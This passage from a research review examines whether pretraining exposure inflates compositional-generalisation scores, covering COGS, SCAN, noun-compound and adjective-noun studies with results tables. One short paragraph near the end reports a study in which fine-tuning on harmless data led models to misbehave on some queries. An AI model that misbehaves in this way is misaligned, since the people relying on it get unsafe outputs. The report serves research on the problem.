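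The 51-point gain on COGS also depends on T5-base's low score when trained from scratch. Orhan found that larger networks are harder to train from scratch, so pretraining added 21 points for Marian, 51 for T5-base and 69 for a T5 model with about three billion parameters. With pretraining, all three scored between 83 and 84 percent.

### Why the benchmark loses its control

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) object to these scores in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. COGS borrows its design from experiments in which psychologists teach people an invented word and see how they use it. In the best known, from 1958, a child sees one "wug" and has to give the plural. Kim and colleagues point out that if the test used a slug instead, a child who says "slugs" may have heard that word before, so the answer is no evidence that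 the child knows a rule for plurals.

COGS uses real words, which causes no trouble for a network trained only on COGS. But T5 had trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of English web text. It may therefore have seen "hedgehog" as an object, the position that COGS withholds, and it will have seen the word far more than once. Either can undermine the test. Kim and colleagues did not count how often "hedgehog" occurs in C4, but they considered it unlikely that the word never occurs there as an object.

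The concern applies mainly to the lexical cases, where the gains were. On the unmodified benchmark, T5-base scored 96.3 percent on the lexical cases and 5.3 percent on the structural ones, and the largest T5 scored 97.4 and 0.6 percent. Kim and colleagues did not try to control exposure to structures. They would have had to remove every sentence with three or more nested prepositional phrases from the pretraining data, which is hard with a very large corpus and impossible with a private one.

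### Two ways to hide a word

Kim and colleagues used two methods to replace the held-out words, in both the sentence and the formula, with substitutes that could not have appeared in T5's pretraining data.

Their *novel strings* are sequences of letters. "Emma liked the hedgehog" becomes "Emma liked the bahufowu", and the formula changes to match. They made four sets, with short strings (7 to 14 letters) or long ones (15 to 29), and with letters drawn at random or alternating between consonants and vowels. They checked that none of the strings occurred in C4. T5 breaks an unknown string into familiar pieces, so it can read and write "bahufowu" with its existing vocabulary.

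Kim and colleagues also used *new embeddings*. A language model represents each item in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. The researchers added 21 new items to T5's vocabulary, one for each held-out word, so they knew without searching that the pretraining data didn't contain the new items. They tried starting the new embeddings from random numbers, from the average of all existing embeddings with some noise, and from leftover embeddings that T5's developers had included but never used.

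They then fine-tuned T5-base on each modified training set for 300,000 steps (about 398 passes through the data), with five random seeds. They made sure the model handled every training sentence containing a held-out word perfectly, since a model that hasn't learned "The bahufowu ate the cake" can't be expected to generalise from it.

#### A control for odd words

A model might fail on "The girl saw the bahufowu" because it cannot put a known noun into a new position, or because it handles strange words badly in any position. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues wrote 12,000 extra test sentences that keep the held-out words in the positions they had in training. If the training sentence is "The bahufowu ate the cake", the control sentence is "The bahufowu ate the donut", where the word is just as strange but its position is familiar.

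The table shows T5-base's accuracy in percent. The third column covers the 18 lexical cases, and the last covers all 21.

| Held-out words | Familiar position | New position | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| Long random strings | 78.3 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| Short random strings | 75.0 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| Long consonant–vowel strings | 73.9 | 79.5 | 69.0 |
| Short consonant–vowel strings | 69.9 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
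| New embeddings, random start | 79.3 | 36.8 | 32.3 |
| New embeddings, average start | 37.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| New embeddings, unused slots | 40.4 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

With novel strings, the total fell by 14 to 19 points, and Kim and colleagues call this the amount by which earlier work overestimated T5's ability. The control column suggests a narrower interpretation. T5 did no worse on the strings in new positions than in familiar ones, and in three of the four sets it did 4 to 6 points better. The loss therefore looks like general trouble with odd words, and nothing is left over for a failure to combine. On this evidence, the benefit T5 got from its exposure to "hedgehog" was knowing the word at all, and not having seen it as an object. (The two sets of test sentences differ, so the comparison is approximate.)

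Misspelling probably doesn't explain most of the difficulty. The model has to copy the string exactly into the formula, so if misspelling were the main problem, scores should have been much lower for long random strings than for short ones, but they were about the same.

With new embeddings that started from random numbers, however, T5 lost 18 points on familiar positions and another 42 on new ones. It could produce the new items, which appeared in about 97 percent of its answers to the lexical cases, but those answers were still usually wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the new position itself caused part of the failure. This holds for all three ways of initializing the embeddings, although with the other two, most of the loss already occurred in familiar positions.

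### More pretraining, lower scores?

To test whether exposure inflates scores, Kim and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. They pretrained T5-small from scratch on between one million and one billion tokens of Wikipedia. They also included a version with no pretraining and the released T5-small, which was pretrained on C4. All of the models then learned COGS with new, randomly initialized embeddings.

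| Pretraining tokens | Familiar position | New position | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 87.4 | 74.9 |
| 1 million | 83.4 | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| 5 million | 72.7 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| 25 million | 65.2 | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| 50 million | 68.6 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| 100 million | 94.2 | 91.8 | 78.7 |
| 1 billion | 88.3 | 84.2 | 72.2 |
| 1 trillion (released T5-small) | 80.2 | 32.6 | 27.9 |

A network with no pretraining scored 75 percent, while the fully pretrained one scored 28 percent. Kim and colleagues call this a case of *inverse scaling*, in which more data makes a model worse.

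Accuracy does not decline steadily in the rows in between. It falls to 52 percent at 50 million tokens, jumps to 79 at 100 million, which is higher than with no pretraining, and is still 72 at a billion. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.29 between the amount of pretraining and accuracy, which is not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07). Nearly all of this correlation comes from the last row. The rank correlation of the eight averages above is about −0.31, and about +0.04 without the released T5-small.

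The last row has a thousand times more data than the row above, and its data come from web pages instead of Wikipedia. Either difference could have caused the drop.

The gap between familiar and new positions is more informative. It is 2 to 8 points in every row except the last, where it is 48. The dip at 25 and 50 million tokens is therefore another case of general trouble with odd words, while the released model's trouble is mostly with new positions. T5-small lost the ability to move these items into a new position somewhere between a billion Wikipedia tokens and a trillion web tokens, but the experiment can't show where or why.

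### Is it enough to split the fine-tuning data?

One defence of the original scores is that T5's pretraining data contained no COGS formulas, even if it included thousands of sentences about hedgehogs. Translating "The girl saw the hedgehog" into a formula would still be a new task for the model, so the benchmark would only need to control the fine-tuning data, as it does.

Kim and colleagues reply that this defence concerns a different question, whether a model can adapt to a task in which certain words appear in new places. COGS was meant to test whether someone who knows what "X saw Y" means can understand "Y saw X" without having encountered it. If the pretraining text already contains "Y saw X", COGS can't test this. They describe this as an argument from principle, and use their experiments to check whether the difference matters in practice.

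The two sides disagree about what the 83 percent is evidence for, so both can accept the same numbers. A company that fine-tunes T5 on ordinary English and uses it on ordinary English should expect performance close to 83 percent, because its users will write about hedgehogs and not invented words like "bahufowu". But that figure isn't directly comparable with the 35 percent that Kim and Linzen reported for a network trained only on COGS, because that network had one sentence from which to learn "hedgehog", while T5 had been pretrained on web text.

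The experiments also give the defence some support. With novel strings, T5 scored equally in familiar and new positions, as the defence's proponents would predict. It could move a string it had never read as an object into object position nearly as well as it could handle that string anywhere. The German-to-French model's score of 83.4 percent also supports the defence.

### Are new embeddings fair to a pretrained model?

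The 51-point drop with new embeddings is the most quoted result against T5, and it deserves the most suspicion. Still, the method needs no access to the pretraining corpus, and people do add new items to a model's vocabulary in practice, for instance to represent new entities. Kim and colleagues also point out that a system working by rules over symbols would behave the same however its symbols were represented. If it can handle "John saw Mary", it can handle "Mary saw John" whatever numbers stand for "Mary". T5 is not such a system, because its accuracy ranged from 6 to 83 percent depending only on how the new words were represented.

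The method is sensitive to a technical setting. Changing only the starting values of the new items' embeddings moved the score from 6 to 32 percent, with the same model and sentences, so the test measures this setting as well as the ability to combine words. Starting from the average of existing embeddings gave the worst score or close to it, although it was meant to make the new items resemble the old ones. Kim and colleagues say they don't know what the equivalent experiment would be for a human learner. A made-up word like "bahufowu" is much closer to what psychologists use, since people hear familiar sounds in a new order.

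The comparison with the network that had no pretraining is also uneven. In that network every word starts from random numbers, so "hedgehog" and its substitute are in the same position as "cat". In a pretrained T5, 21 items start from scratch among thousands whose embeddings the rest of the network adapted to over a trillion tokens of training. This mismatch between old and new words may explain the results across studies better than exposure does. Accuracy on COGS was high when all the English words were about equally new (75 percent for the untrained T5-small, 83 for the German-to-French model) or equally familiar (83 for T5), lower when the held-out words were strange strings (64 to 69), and lowest when they were alien items (6 to 32). This explanation is a conjecture, because the figures come from different models and set-ups.

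T5's score on the novel strings is the better estimate of how it would handle an unknown word in use. Its score with new embeddings is what Kim and colleagues call a lower bound, so it would be a mistake to attribute 51 of T5's 83 points to memory.

### Replacing words changes the ranking

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) extended the word-replacement test to other models and benchmarks. They mainly asked whether different tests of compositional generalisation agree about which model is best. They compared six models on 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, and two collections of questions paired with database queries, GeoQuery and Spider. Only T5 and BART were pretrained. The other models were two recurrent networks, a Transformer and a network with a built-in grammar component (BTG).

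Sun and colleagues computed Kendall's τ for each pair of splits, which is 1 when both rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The average was 0.22. If there are no ties, this means two splits agree on which of two models is better about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Repeating the same split with other random seeds gave 0.76, so randomness in training explains only some of the disagreement. Of the 153 pairs, 10 reached 0.7, their threshold for high agreement.

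Pretraining does not guarantee success on a given split. T5 and BART scored 82.9 and 78.6 percent on COGS, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95.0 percent and BART scored 0.4 percent.

Sun and colleagues then replaced words with novel strings in three of the datasets. In the table, "CV" strings alternate consonants and vowels, while "random" strings do not. The GeoQuery split is a maximum-divergence split adapted to human-written questions.

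| Test and wording | T5 | BART | Transformer | Recurrent network (one direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, original | 82.9 | 78.6 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
| COGS, CV strings | 50.0 | 44.5 | 57.6 | 22.6 |
| COGS, random strings | 48.0 | 33.5 | 56.6 | 22.3 |
| SCAN "turn left", original | 70.3 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 61.1 |
| SCAN "turn left", CV strings | 20.0 | 37.7 | 60.4 | 69.4 |
| SCAN "turn left", random strings | 17.7 | 23.9 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
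| GeoQuery, original | 54.1 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 35.8 |
| GeoQuery, CV strings | 43.3 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| GeoQuery, random strings | 43.1 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 35.5 |

With new words, the pretrained models lost accuracy on all three tests. The accuracy of the networks trained from scratch barely changed, except for the recurrent network on SCAN, whose results varied by 13 to 18 points between seeds. A Transformer trained only on COGS beat T5 on that test, and on SCAN's "turn left" test T5 fell from first place to well behind the networks it had beaten. On GeoQuery, T5 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 16 points to about 6.

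Replacement hurts only pretrained models, with one exception. BTG, which had no pretraining, fell from 79.0 percent to 69.0 and 65.8 percent on GeoQuery's random split.

That random split also serves as a control because it doesn't require new combinations. When the words changed, T5 lost 3 to 4 points on it and BART lost 5 to 9. On the maximum-divergence split, T5 lost 11 points and BART about 7. The general effect of odd words therefore explains about a third of that loss for T5, and could explain most or all of it for BART.

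T5's score on COGS also fell about twice as far as Kim and colleagues had found with the same kind of strings (33 to 35 points against 14 to 19). The difference may be due to training time, since Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for five times as many steps on the strings as on the original words, while Sun and colleagues followed Orhan's procedure. If so, some of the drop on new words comes from too little training.

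The scoring rule can change scores more than these effects do. T5 puts spaces in slightly different places from the reference formulas, and Sun and colleagues found that it scored zero on all of COGS under a strict text comparison. It scores 82.9 only when differences in spacing are ignored.

Sun and colleagues conclude that controlling the words helps make findings more consistent across benchmarks, but their evidence is thin. Replacing the words clearly changes the ranking without making the benchmarks agree. The average agreement between the edited and unedited splits rose from 0.25 to 0.26. Agreement among the edited splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41, though it rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with SCAN left out.

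The ranking of models that match images with captions changes in a similar way. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues kept the words unchanged and sorted the test items by whether their combinations of attribute and object occur in COCO, an image collection that stands in for the training data. In one benchmark, 79.8 percent of the combinations in correct captions occur there, compared with 41.8 percent of those in wrong captions, so a model that prefers familiar combinations will often pick correctly. Only 1.2 percent of the test items contained no combination from COCO. When Peng and colleagues scored only items where this cue doesn't help, the models ranked in a different order.

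### A test where made-up words changed little

Fu and Frank (2024), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, reached the opposite conclusion about pretraining data. Their task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each test item combines two simpler inferences. The first is whether an action happened. Someone who "manages to" do something does it, someone who "fails to" doesn't, and someone who "tries to" may or may not. The second is whether one action implies another, as catching a dog implies catching a pet. So "A man tries to catch his dog" leaves open whether "A man catches his pet" is true.

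Fu and Frank combined three kinds of verb with three kinds of ordinary inference, which gave nine combinations. They held out each combination in turn, trained the pretrained model RoBERTa on the other eight and averaged the nine scores. They mainly wanted to know what happens when a model learns the two kinds of inference one after the other instead of together. To check whether pretraining had affected the answer, they repeated the experiment with made-up words in place of the verbs and 438 pairs of related words. For example, "blicke" replaced "manage", and "ozf" and "yqj" replaced "dog" and "pet".

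| Training order | Real words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 46.2 | 39.3 |
| Verbs first | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary inferences first | 34.6 | 33.9 |

Training in stages was still worse than training on everything together, and learning the verbs first was still better than learning them second. Fu and Frank concluded from this that data seen in pretraining had not affected their results. That is right for the order of the three rows, but the accuracy gap between training in stages and training on everything together shrank from 8 points to 3 when verbs came first, and from 12 to 5 when they came second. Accuracy when training on everything together also fell by 7 points.

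That 7-point fall resembles T5's drop on novel strings. RoBERTa got both simple inferences right for 92.9 percent of the items with real words and 81.4 percent of those with made-up words. Dividing its accuracy on the combined inference by these figures gives 0.50 and 0.48, so with made-up words it got more of the simple inferences wrong but combined them about as well.

The scores are also too low for the test to show much inflation. Five of the nine combinations have the answer "neither", so always giving that answer would average 55.6 percent, well above RoBERTa's 46.2. RoBERTa averaged 86 percent on the combinations with verbs like "try", where the answer is always "neither", but only 36 percent with verbs like "manage" and 19 percent with verbs like "fail". RoBERTa hardly combines inferences with real words, so pretraining could not have inflated its scores much, and the small drops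 in the staged conditions are weak evidence that exposure is harmless. Llama-2-7B, a much larger model that Fu and Frank tested with real words only, scored 49.5 percent, which is also below 55.6.

Made-up words can also affect one ability but not another in the same study. English speakers avoid phrases such as "the asleep cat", even when the adjective is an invented one of the same type. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models avoided such phrases with familiar adjectives but not with invented ones. The models could still work out the meaning of an invented noun for a container from the preceding text, and like people, they preferred to let the container's name stand for its contents. Larger models were better at interpreting new combinations of this kind.

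## Large language models with no known training set (2024–2026)

Every control described so far requires a training set that the evaluator can divide, filter or rewrite. Researchers usually test today's large language models without one, by putting a question in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. The model answers from what it learned in pretraining, and most developers of leading models keep their pretraining text secret. Outsiders can't check whether that text contains "fishing guide", and it certainly contains "guide", so a lexical split is impossible.

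Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, argue that SCAN, COGS and similar benchmarks are a poor fit for such models, because the benchmarks' controlled splits suit networks trained from scratch and pretraining text probably already covers their simplified English. The argument is right about models that only receive a prompt. It is weaker for fine-tuned models, because the evaluator still controls the last stage of training and can replace the held-out words, as Kim and colleagues did in COGS.

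Publishing the pretraining text would help only in part. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may have learned the answer to a test item from related cases even if the item itself was not in its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls on developers to publish the overlap themselves.

For now, researchers use other methods in place of a train-test split. They coin new phrases, compare rare phrases with common ones, count phrases in open collections of text, replace words with synonyms, and control the examples in the prompt.

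### Newly coined compounds

Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, started from compounds that psycholinguists had coined for an experiment on people, such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash". People interpret these quite predictably. They tend to take the modifier to describe how the thing is made or used if the head is a man-made object, and an essential property, such as where it grows, if the head is a natural kind.

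Li and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain 38 of these compounds, using three prompt wordings and four levels of randomness. They sorted its answers by the relation each expressed. In the best setting, the proportions of these relations had a correlation of .93 with those in people's answers. They could not tell whether the original experiment was in GPT-3's training data, so they coined more compounds that shared no words with the first set. GPT-3's results were similar.

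GPT-3 might still have relied on its knowledge of individual words. If skillets are usually for cooking something, "stew skillet" is easy to explain without any general principle about man-made objects. Li and colleagues therefore replaced both nouns with random strings and defined them in the prompt. For example, a "gmtomflxri" was a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" was a piece of furniture, so a "gmtomflxri putrlv" was a banana table. The correlation with people's answers fell to .105. Even at the best setting, about a third of the answers were unusable, and in about 30 percent of those GPT-3 had swapped head and modifier, as when it defined the banana table as a banana.

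The fall from .93 to .105 overstates how much worse GPT-3 did without the familiar words. Nobody asked people about the banana table, so the lower figure compares GPT-3's answers on one set of compounds with people's answers on another. Nobody checked how well GPT-3 handled a nonsense string outside a compound, either. A control of that kind explained all of T5's loss on made-up words in COGS.

Li and colleagues also warn that the distribution of the component words in GPT-3's training text may have affected all their results. They couldn't check this because the text is not public. They found their newly coined compounds reassuring, but not a substitute for auditing the training data.

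### Established compounds against rare ones

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, compared GPT-3's performance on two sets of compounds. They cleaned the first, a 2013 test collection, by removing 32 test compounds that also occurred in the training set. The cleaned set has 110 established compounds, such as "access road". The second has 105 compounds, such as "chocolate crocodile", that are rare in C4 or missing from it but that people should be able to interpret.

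GPT-3 saw ten solved examples and then paraphrased each compound, and online workers voted on whether the paraphrases were acceptable. They accepted 95.64 percent of its paraphrases of established compounds and 83.81 percent of its paraphrases of rare ones. They accepted 73.33 percent of the paraphrases that people had written for the rare compounds. Coil and Shwartz suspect that the workers who wrote these were hurrying, and they also found that the judges had rejected some reasonable human paraphrases.

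The 12-point drop could have occurred because memorization no longer helped or because the compounds were harder. A human score on the established set would have helped distinguish these explanations, but there isn't one.

Coil and Shwartz looked for copying more directly by searching C4 for every sequence of three, four or five words in GPT-3's paraphrases. Between 34 and 94 percent of the sequences occurred there, depending on their length and the test set. They concluded that GPT-3 owes much of its success to copying definitions, and that copying helps less with rare compounds. In the established set, 97 percent of the sequences found in C4 came from correct paraphrases, compared with 80 percent in the rare set.

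Those two figures are close to the overall shares of correct paraphrases, 96 and 84 percent, so wording that occurs on the web was about as likely to be correct as any other. Ordinary English sentences also contain three-word sequences that somebody has written before. Counting the overlap in human-written paraphrases would show how much to expect without copying.

GPT-3 wrongly defined "chocolate crocodile" as a large, aggressive reptile native to Africa. This error is better evidence of a shortcut because the definition uses the head and ignores the modifier, like the rule that "guide" means TOPIC.

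Qiu, Chersoni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Put to the Test on Chinese Noun Compounds*, returned to the older task of choosing a relation from a fixed list. They labelled 1,514 compounds from a Chinese newspaper using 12 relations. The best model, Qwen-plus, chose the annotators' majority label 36 percent of the time. Always answering FOR, the most common label, would be right about 28 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 8 percent of the time, no better than picking at random, but its top five choices included the right label 69 percent of the time.

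These low scores reflect the labels as much as the models. On average, the labels that two annotators gave a compound overlapped by only 41 percent, and a model given only a prompt has no training examples from which to learn the annotators' habits.

### Phrases that are missing from an open corpus

Some researchers use the public corpus C4 as a stand-in for the secret pretraining text. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) did this in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* with questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" The answer depends on both the adjective and the noun. A fake watch is usually still a watch, but a counterfeit dollar bill isn't a dollar bill. Their dataset has human ratings, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", for 798 adjective-noun phrases, 180 of which never occur in C4.

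In one experiment, a short text determined the answer, for example by explaining that a fake crowd consisted of paid actors. The largest models, including Llama 3 70B, did about as well as people. All but one of the models did as well on phrases not found in C4 as on common ones, though only six of the 28 phrases were missing from C4.

The full collection gives better evidence. Ross and colleagues first counted a rating as correct if it was close to the human average. By this measure, only Llama 3 70B beat a single-word baseline, a rule that uses only the adjective and gives "definitely yes" for words like "homemade" and "unsure" for words like "fake".

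A stricter measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the full distribution of a model's ratings with that of people's ratings. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The adjective rule scored .40, worse than spreading the ratings evenly (.34). Llama 3 70B scored .17, both overall and on the 180 missing phrases, so it didn't need to have seen a phrase to rate it roughly as people do.

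The remaining errors resemble lexical memorisation. The models struggled when the answer was unusual for the adjective, as with "homemade cat", which many people would say is not a cat.

A phrase that is missing from C4 may still occur in a model's own training text. A search for the exact phrase also misses paraphrases, such as "the scarf was counterfeit". The model might also infer by analogy that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch.

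*Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) tests whether analogy to known phrases can account for judgements about new ones. The researchers built a program that stores human ratings of common phrases and rates a new phrase by averaging the ratings of up to five of its nearest neighbours. On new phrases, the program's ratings diverged from people's by .25, against .17 for Llama 3 70B. It failed badly on "homemade money" because nearly all the "homemade" phrases in its memory are rated "yes". The program's errors explained only 12 percent of the variation in Llama's errors.

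Ross and colleagues conclude that the model probably combines the meanings of the two words. Their evidence is suggestive, but their program had only 279 phrases, and Llama's training data contains vastly more. They concede that they can't fully tell whether analogy itself is flawed or the program had too few phrases to draw analogies with.

### When identical scores point to a constant answer

Dhar and colleagues reach a less favourable result for adjectives and nouns. They gave 12 open models, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, three tests:

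- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A small elephant is an animal, but not a small animal.
- CompComb asks which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For "coat", the right choice is "trenchcoat" and the wrong one is "turncoat".

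Instruction tuning and larger model size often lowered the scores. On AddOne, for example, Llama-2-7B's weighted F1 fell from 78 to 18 after instruction tuning. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each answer according to how common that answer is.) Dhar and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability don't reliably carry over to combining words.

Another explanation is that several models probably gave the same answer to every question. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, and five of the 12 scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. Always giving the same answer produces a weighted F1 of 33.33 if the two answers are equally common, and 78.49 if the chosen answer is right about 85 percent of the time. If so, the high AddOne scores before instruction training did not reflect ability, and the drop afterwards does not show that the models lost any.

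Dhar and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from each model's internal vectors. It consistently beat chance, which they take as evidence that the models represent the combined meaning even when their answers are wrong. But the classifier may just have memorised that "alleged" predicts "no", because they compare it with a random baseline but describe no lexical split.

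### A popularity score for test items

Some developers of smaller models do publish their pretraining text, which allows researchers to measure overlap directly. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, did so for four models: OLMo 1B and 7B, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. Their popularity score works as follows:

1. Take every run of seven consecutive tokens in the test item. An item of ten tokens has four such runs.
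2. Count how often each run occurs in the model's pretraining text, using a searchable index.
3. Rank the counts across the test set and divide them into ten equal groups. Each run gets a popularity from 1 (rarest) to 10 (most common).
4. Average the popularity of the item's runs.

In symbols, if G is the set of runs in item x,

IPS(x) = (1 / |G|) × Σ popularity(g), summed over every run g in G.

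Most of their tests offer a right and a wrong option. For these they calculate how much more popular the right one is:

(IPS of right option − IPS of wrong option) / IPS of right option

In an invented example, if the right option scores 6 and the wrong one scores 3, the result is 0.5. Swapping the two scores gives −1.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then divided each test at the median and compared accuracy on the two halves. The largest gap, up to 20 percent, was on PIQA, where a model chooses the sensible way to do an everyday task from two options. The gaps on grammar tests were marginal.

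PIQA's "popular" items are thus the ones whose right answer has more familiar wording than the wrong answer. A model that picks the more familiar wording gets them right without knowing anything about the task. But people may write about the right method more often because it works, so some of the gap could reflect legitimate knowledge.

### Replacing words with synonyms

To test whether familiar wording causes the higher scores, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs in each item with WordNet synonyms, which are mostly rarer but should leave the right answer unchanged. The table gives the range over the four models. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, COPA for the more plausible cause or effect, and WinoGrande for what a pronoun refers to. The last three rows are grammar tests.

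| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61–71% | 45–54% | 24–27% | 16–18 |
| PIQA | 74–79% | 62–65% | 16–18% | 12–15 |
| COPA | 79–85% | 58–65% | 20–28% | 16–22 |
| WinoGrande | 60–69% | 54–62% | 7–10% | 4–7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87–90% | 75–76% | 14–16% | 13–14 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94–96% | 82–83% | 12–13% | 12 |
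| Argument structure | 81–82% | 70–71% | 13–15% | 10–12 |

(On a fourth grammar test, of pronouns like "herself", the published accuracies and relative losses don't match.)

Ruzzetti and colleagues highlight the losses of 16 to 27.5 percent on the first three tests and conclude that the models rely too much on familiar wording, especially for tasks that need more than grammar. PIQA doesn't fit that contrast well, because it lost about as many points as subject–verb agreement did. Agreement doesn't depend on which noun is the subject, and popularity had made little difference to the grammar scores. The replacement itself must therefore lower performance somewhat in general, much as made-up words did for T5 even in familiar positions.

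Rarer synonyms may make an item harder for any reader. Some may also not fit the sentence, since synonyms rarely share all their meanings. Llama 3.1 8B judged a sample of the reworded items and found that about 95 percent kept their meaning, but that doesn't measure whether they were equally easy to read. Human scores on the reworded items would help measure this. Another check would be replacing rare words with common synonyms, which should raise accuracy if it depends on familiar wording.

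Copied test items, at least, do not explain the effect. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked whether each model could reproduce the second half of an item from the first, and they applied standard tests for whether a model was trained on a given text. Neither method predicted which items the model got right. Overlap in wording can therefore affect scores even when a search for copies finds nothing.

This method needs an index of the whole pretraining text, so it can't be applied to models whose developers keep that text secret. The results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Increasing size alone did not fix the problem in that range, since Pythia 6.9B lost more than Pythia 2.8B on the first three tests.

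### Same form, different meaning

Scivetti and colleagues tested patterns larger than a two-word phrase. "I brushed my hair smooth" follows the pattern subject, verb, object, adjective, which usually means that the action caused the state the adjective describes. The most common verb in this pattern is "make", as in "I made my hair smooth", so "brush" is less familiar there. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same form but a different meaning, because the scholars were alive before the burial.

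They built two tests, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it:

- The meaning test has 435 items built on eight common patterns with less usual words. From "I brushed my hair smooth" it follows that the brushing caused the hair to be smooth.
- The distinction test has 99 items built on five patterns that look identical to patterns in the meaning test. That burying the scholars caused them to be alive contradicts the sentence about the emperor.

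| | Meaning test | Distinction test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | .90 | .46 |
| GPT-4o | .88 | .58 |
| Llama 3 70B | .74 | .52 |
| GPT-3.5 | .60 | .26 |
| People | .90 | .83 |

A system that always applied the more common meaning would get nearly every item in the distinction test wrong. GPT-3.5's score of .26 is more consistent with this than with guessing. This is the same kind of mistake as the "guide" error, but with a grammatical pattern instead of a word.

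The human scores are not fully independent because both come from the researchers themselves. The .90 is the agreement between their labels after they rewrote items until they reached that level, and the .83 is one researcher's agreement with another. The researchers tested GPT-o1 on only a subset of the items because of the cost. Still, these problems can't explain drops as large as 30 points for GPT-4o and 44 for GPT-o1.

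The link to pretraining is less certain. Scivetti and colleagues assumed that the patterns in the distinction test are less frequent than their lookalikes, but had no annotated text to count them in. The distinction test could also be harder because its patterns have no typical verb, or because its second sentences are odd, such as the claim that a burial caused someone to be alive.

### Words shared with the prompt

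The solved examples in a prompt act as a small training set that the evaluator controls, so they can reintroduce lexical overlap with the test items. Scivetti and colleagues compared prompts containing three examples from their meaning test with prompts containing three from SNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs.

| Test and examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
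| Meaning, no examples | .60 | .88 | .74 |
| Meaning, three from the meaning test | .79 | .96 | .91 |
| Meaning, three from SNLI | .59 | .86 | .74 |
| Distinction, no examples | .26 | .58 | .52 |
| Distinction, three from the meaning test | .31 | .57 | .50 |
| Distinction, three from SNLI | .28 | .53 | .57 |

Related examples raised scores on the meaning test by 8 to 19 points, while unrelated ones had no effect. Scivetti and colleagues wrote the second sentences, such as "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", from templates, so an example often has the same wording as the question. The models may have learned the task, or only which answer goes with which template. The same examples hardly helped on the distinction test, where the familiar template needs a different answer.

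Qiu and colleagues report a similar gain on Chinese compounds. In their inference test, a model decides, for example, whether an athlete's having a "stainless steel lunch box" implies that the box is made of stainless steel. Giving a model three examples raised accuracy from 68 to 80 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 77 to 79 for Qwen-plus, but lowered it from 71 to 52 for the small Chinese Alpaca. The examples did not overlap with the test set, but the 3,740 test items come from only 66 templates, about 57 each, so a new example can still share most of its words with many test items.

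Neither study varies only the shared words. To do that, an evaluator could ask about "fishing guide" after each of three examples. "Travel guide" has the same head noun and the same label, "user guide" has the same head noun but a different label, and "leaf blower" shares no words with the test phrase. If the model scores higher after "travel guide" than after "leaf blower", and lower after "user guide", it is copying the label from the example with the same head noun.

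Fine-tuning data pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are in a stated respect, called the condition. Only two complete test items appear in the training set, but 27 percent of the test sentences and 41 percent of the test conditions do.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model misbehave on some queries, and measures how words shared between the data and the queries affect this. Paraphrasing the queries reduced the misbehaviour in all four models. Some of it remained even after heavy rewording and the removal of the most influential words, so shared words were only part of the cause.

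### Older failures that no longer hold

GPT-3 had trouble with phrases defined in the prompt, but this no longer holds for language models in general. In *MAGNIFICo* (2023), which gives English phrases new meanings, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA learned the meanings from descriptions alone, though the smaller MPT-7B struggled. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) describes ten invented idioms, such as "to teleport Odysseus" for an overly technical shortcut that misses the point of an activity. Given the definitions, GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. Ten is a small sample, and the surrounding sentence makes the task easier than explaining a compound of two random strings.

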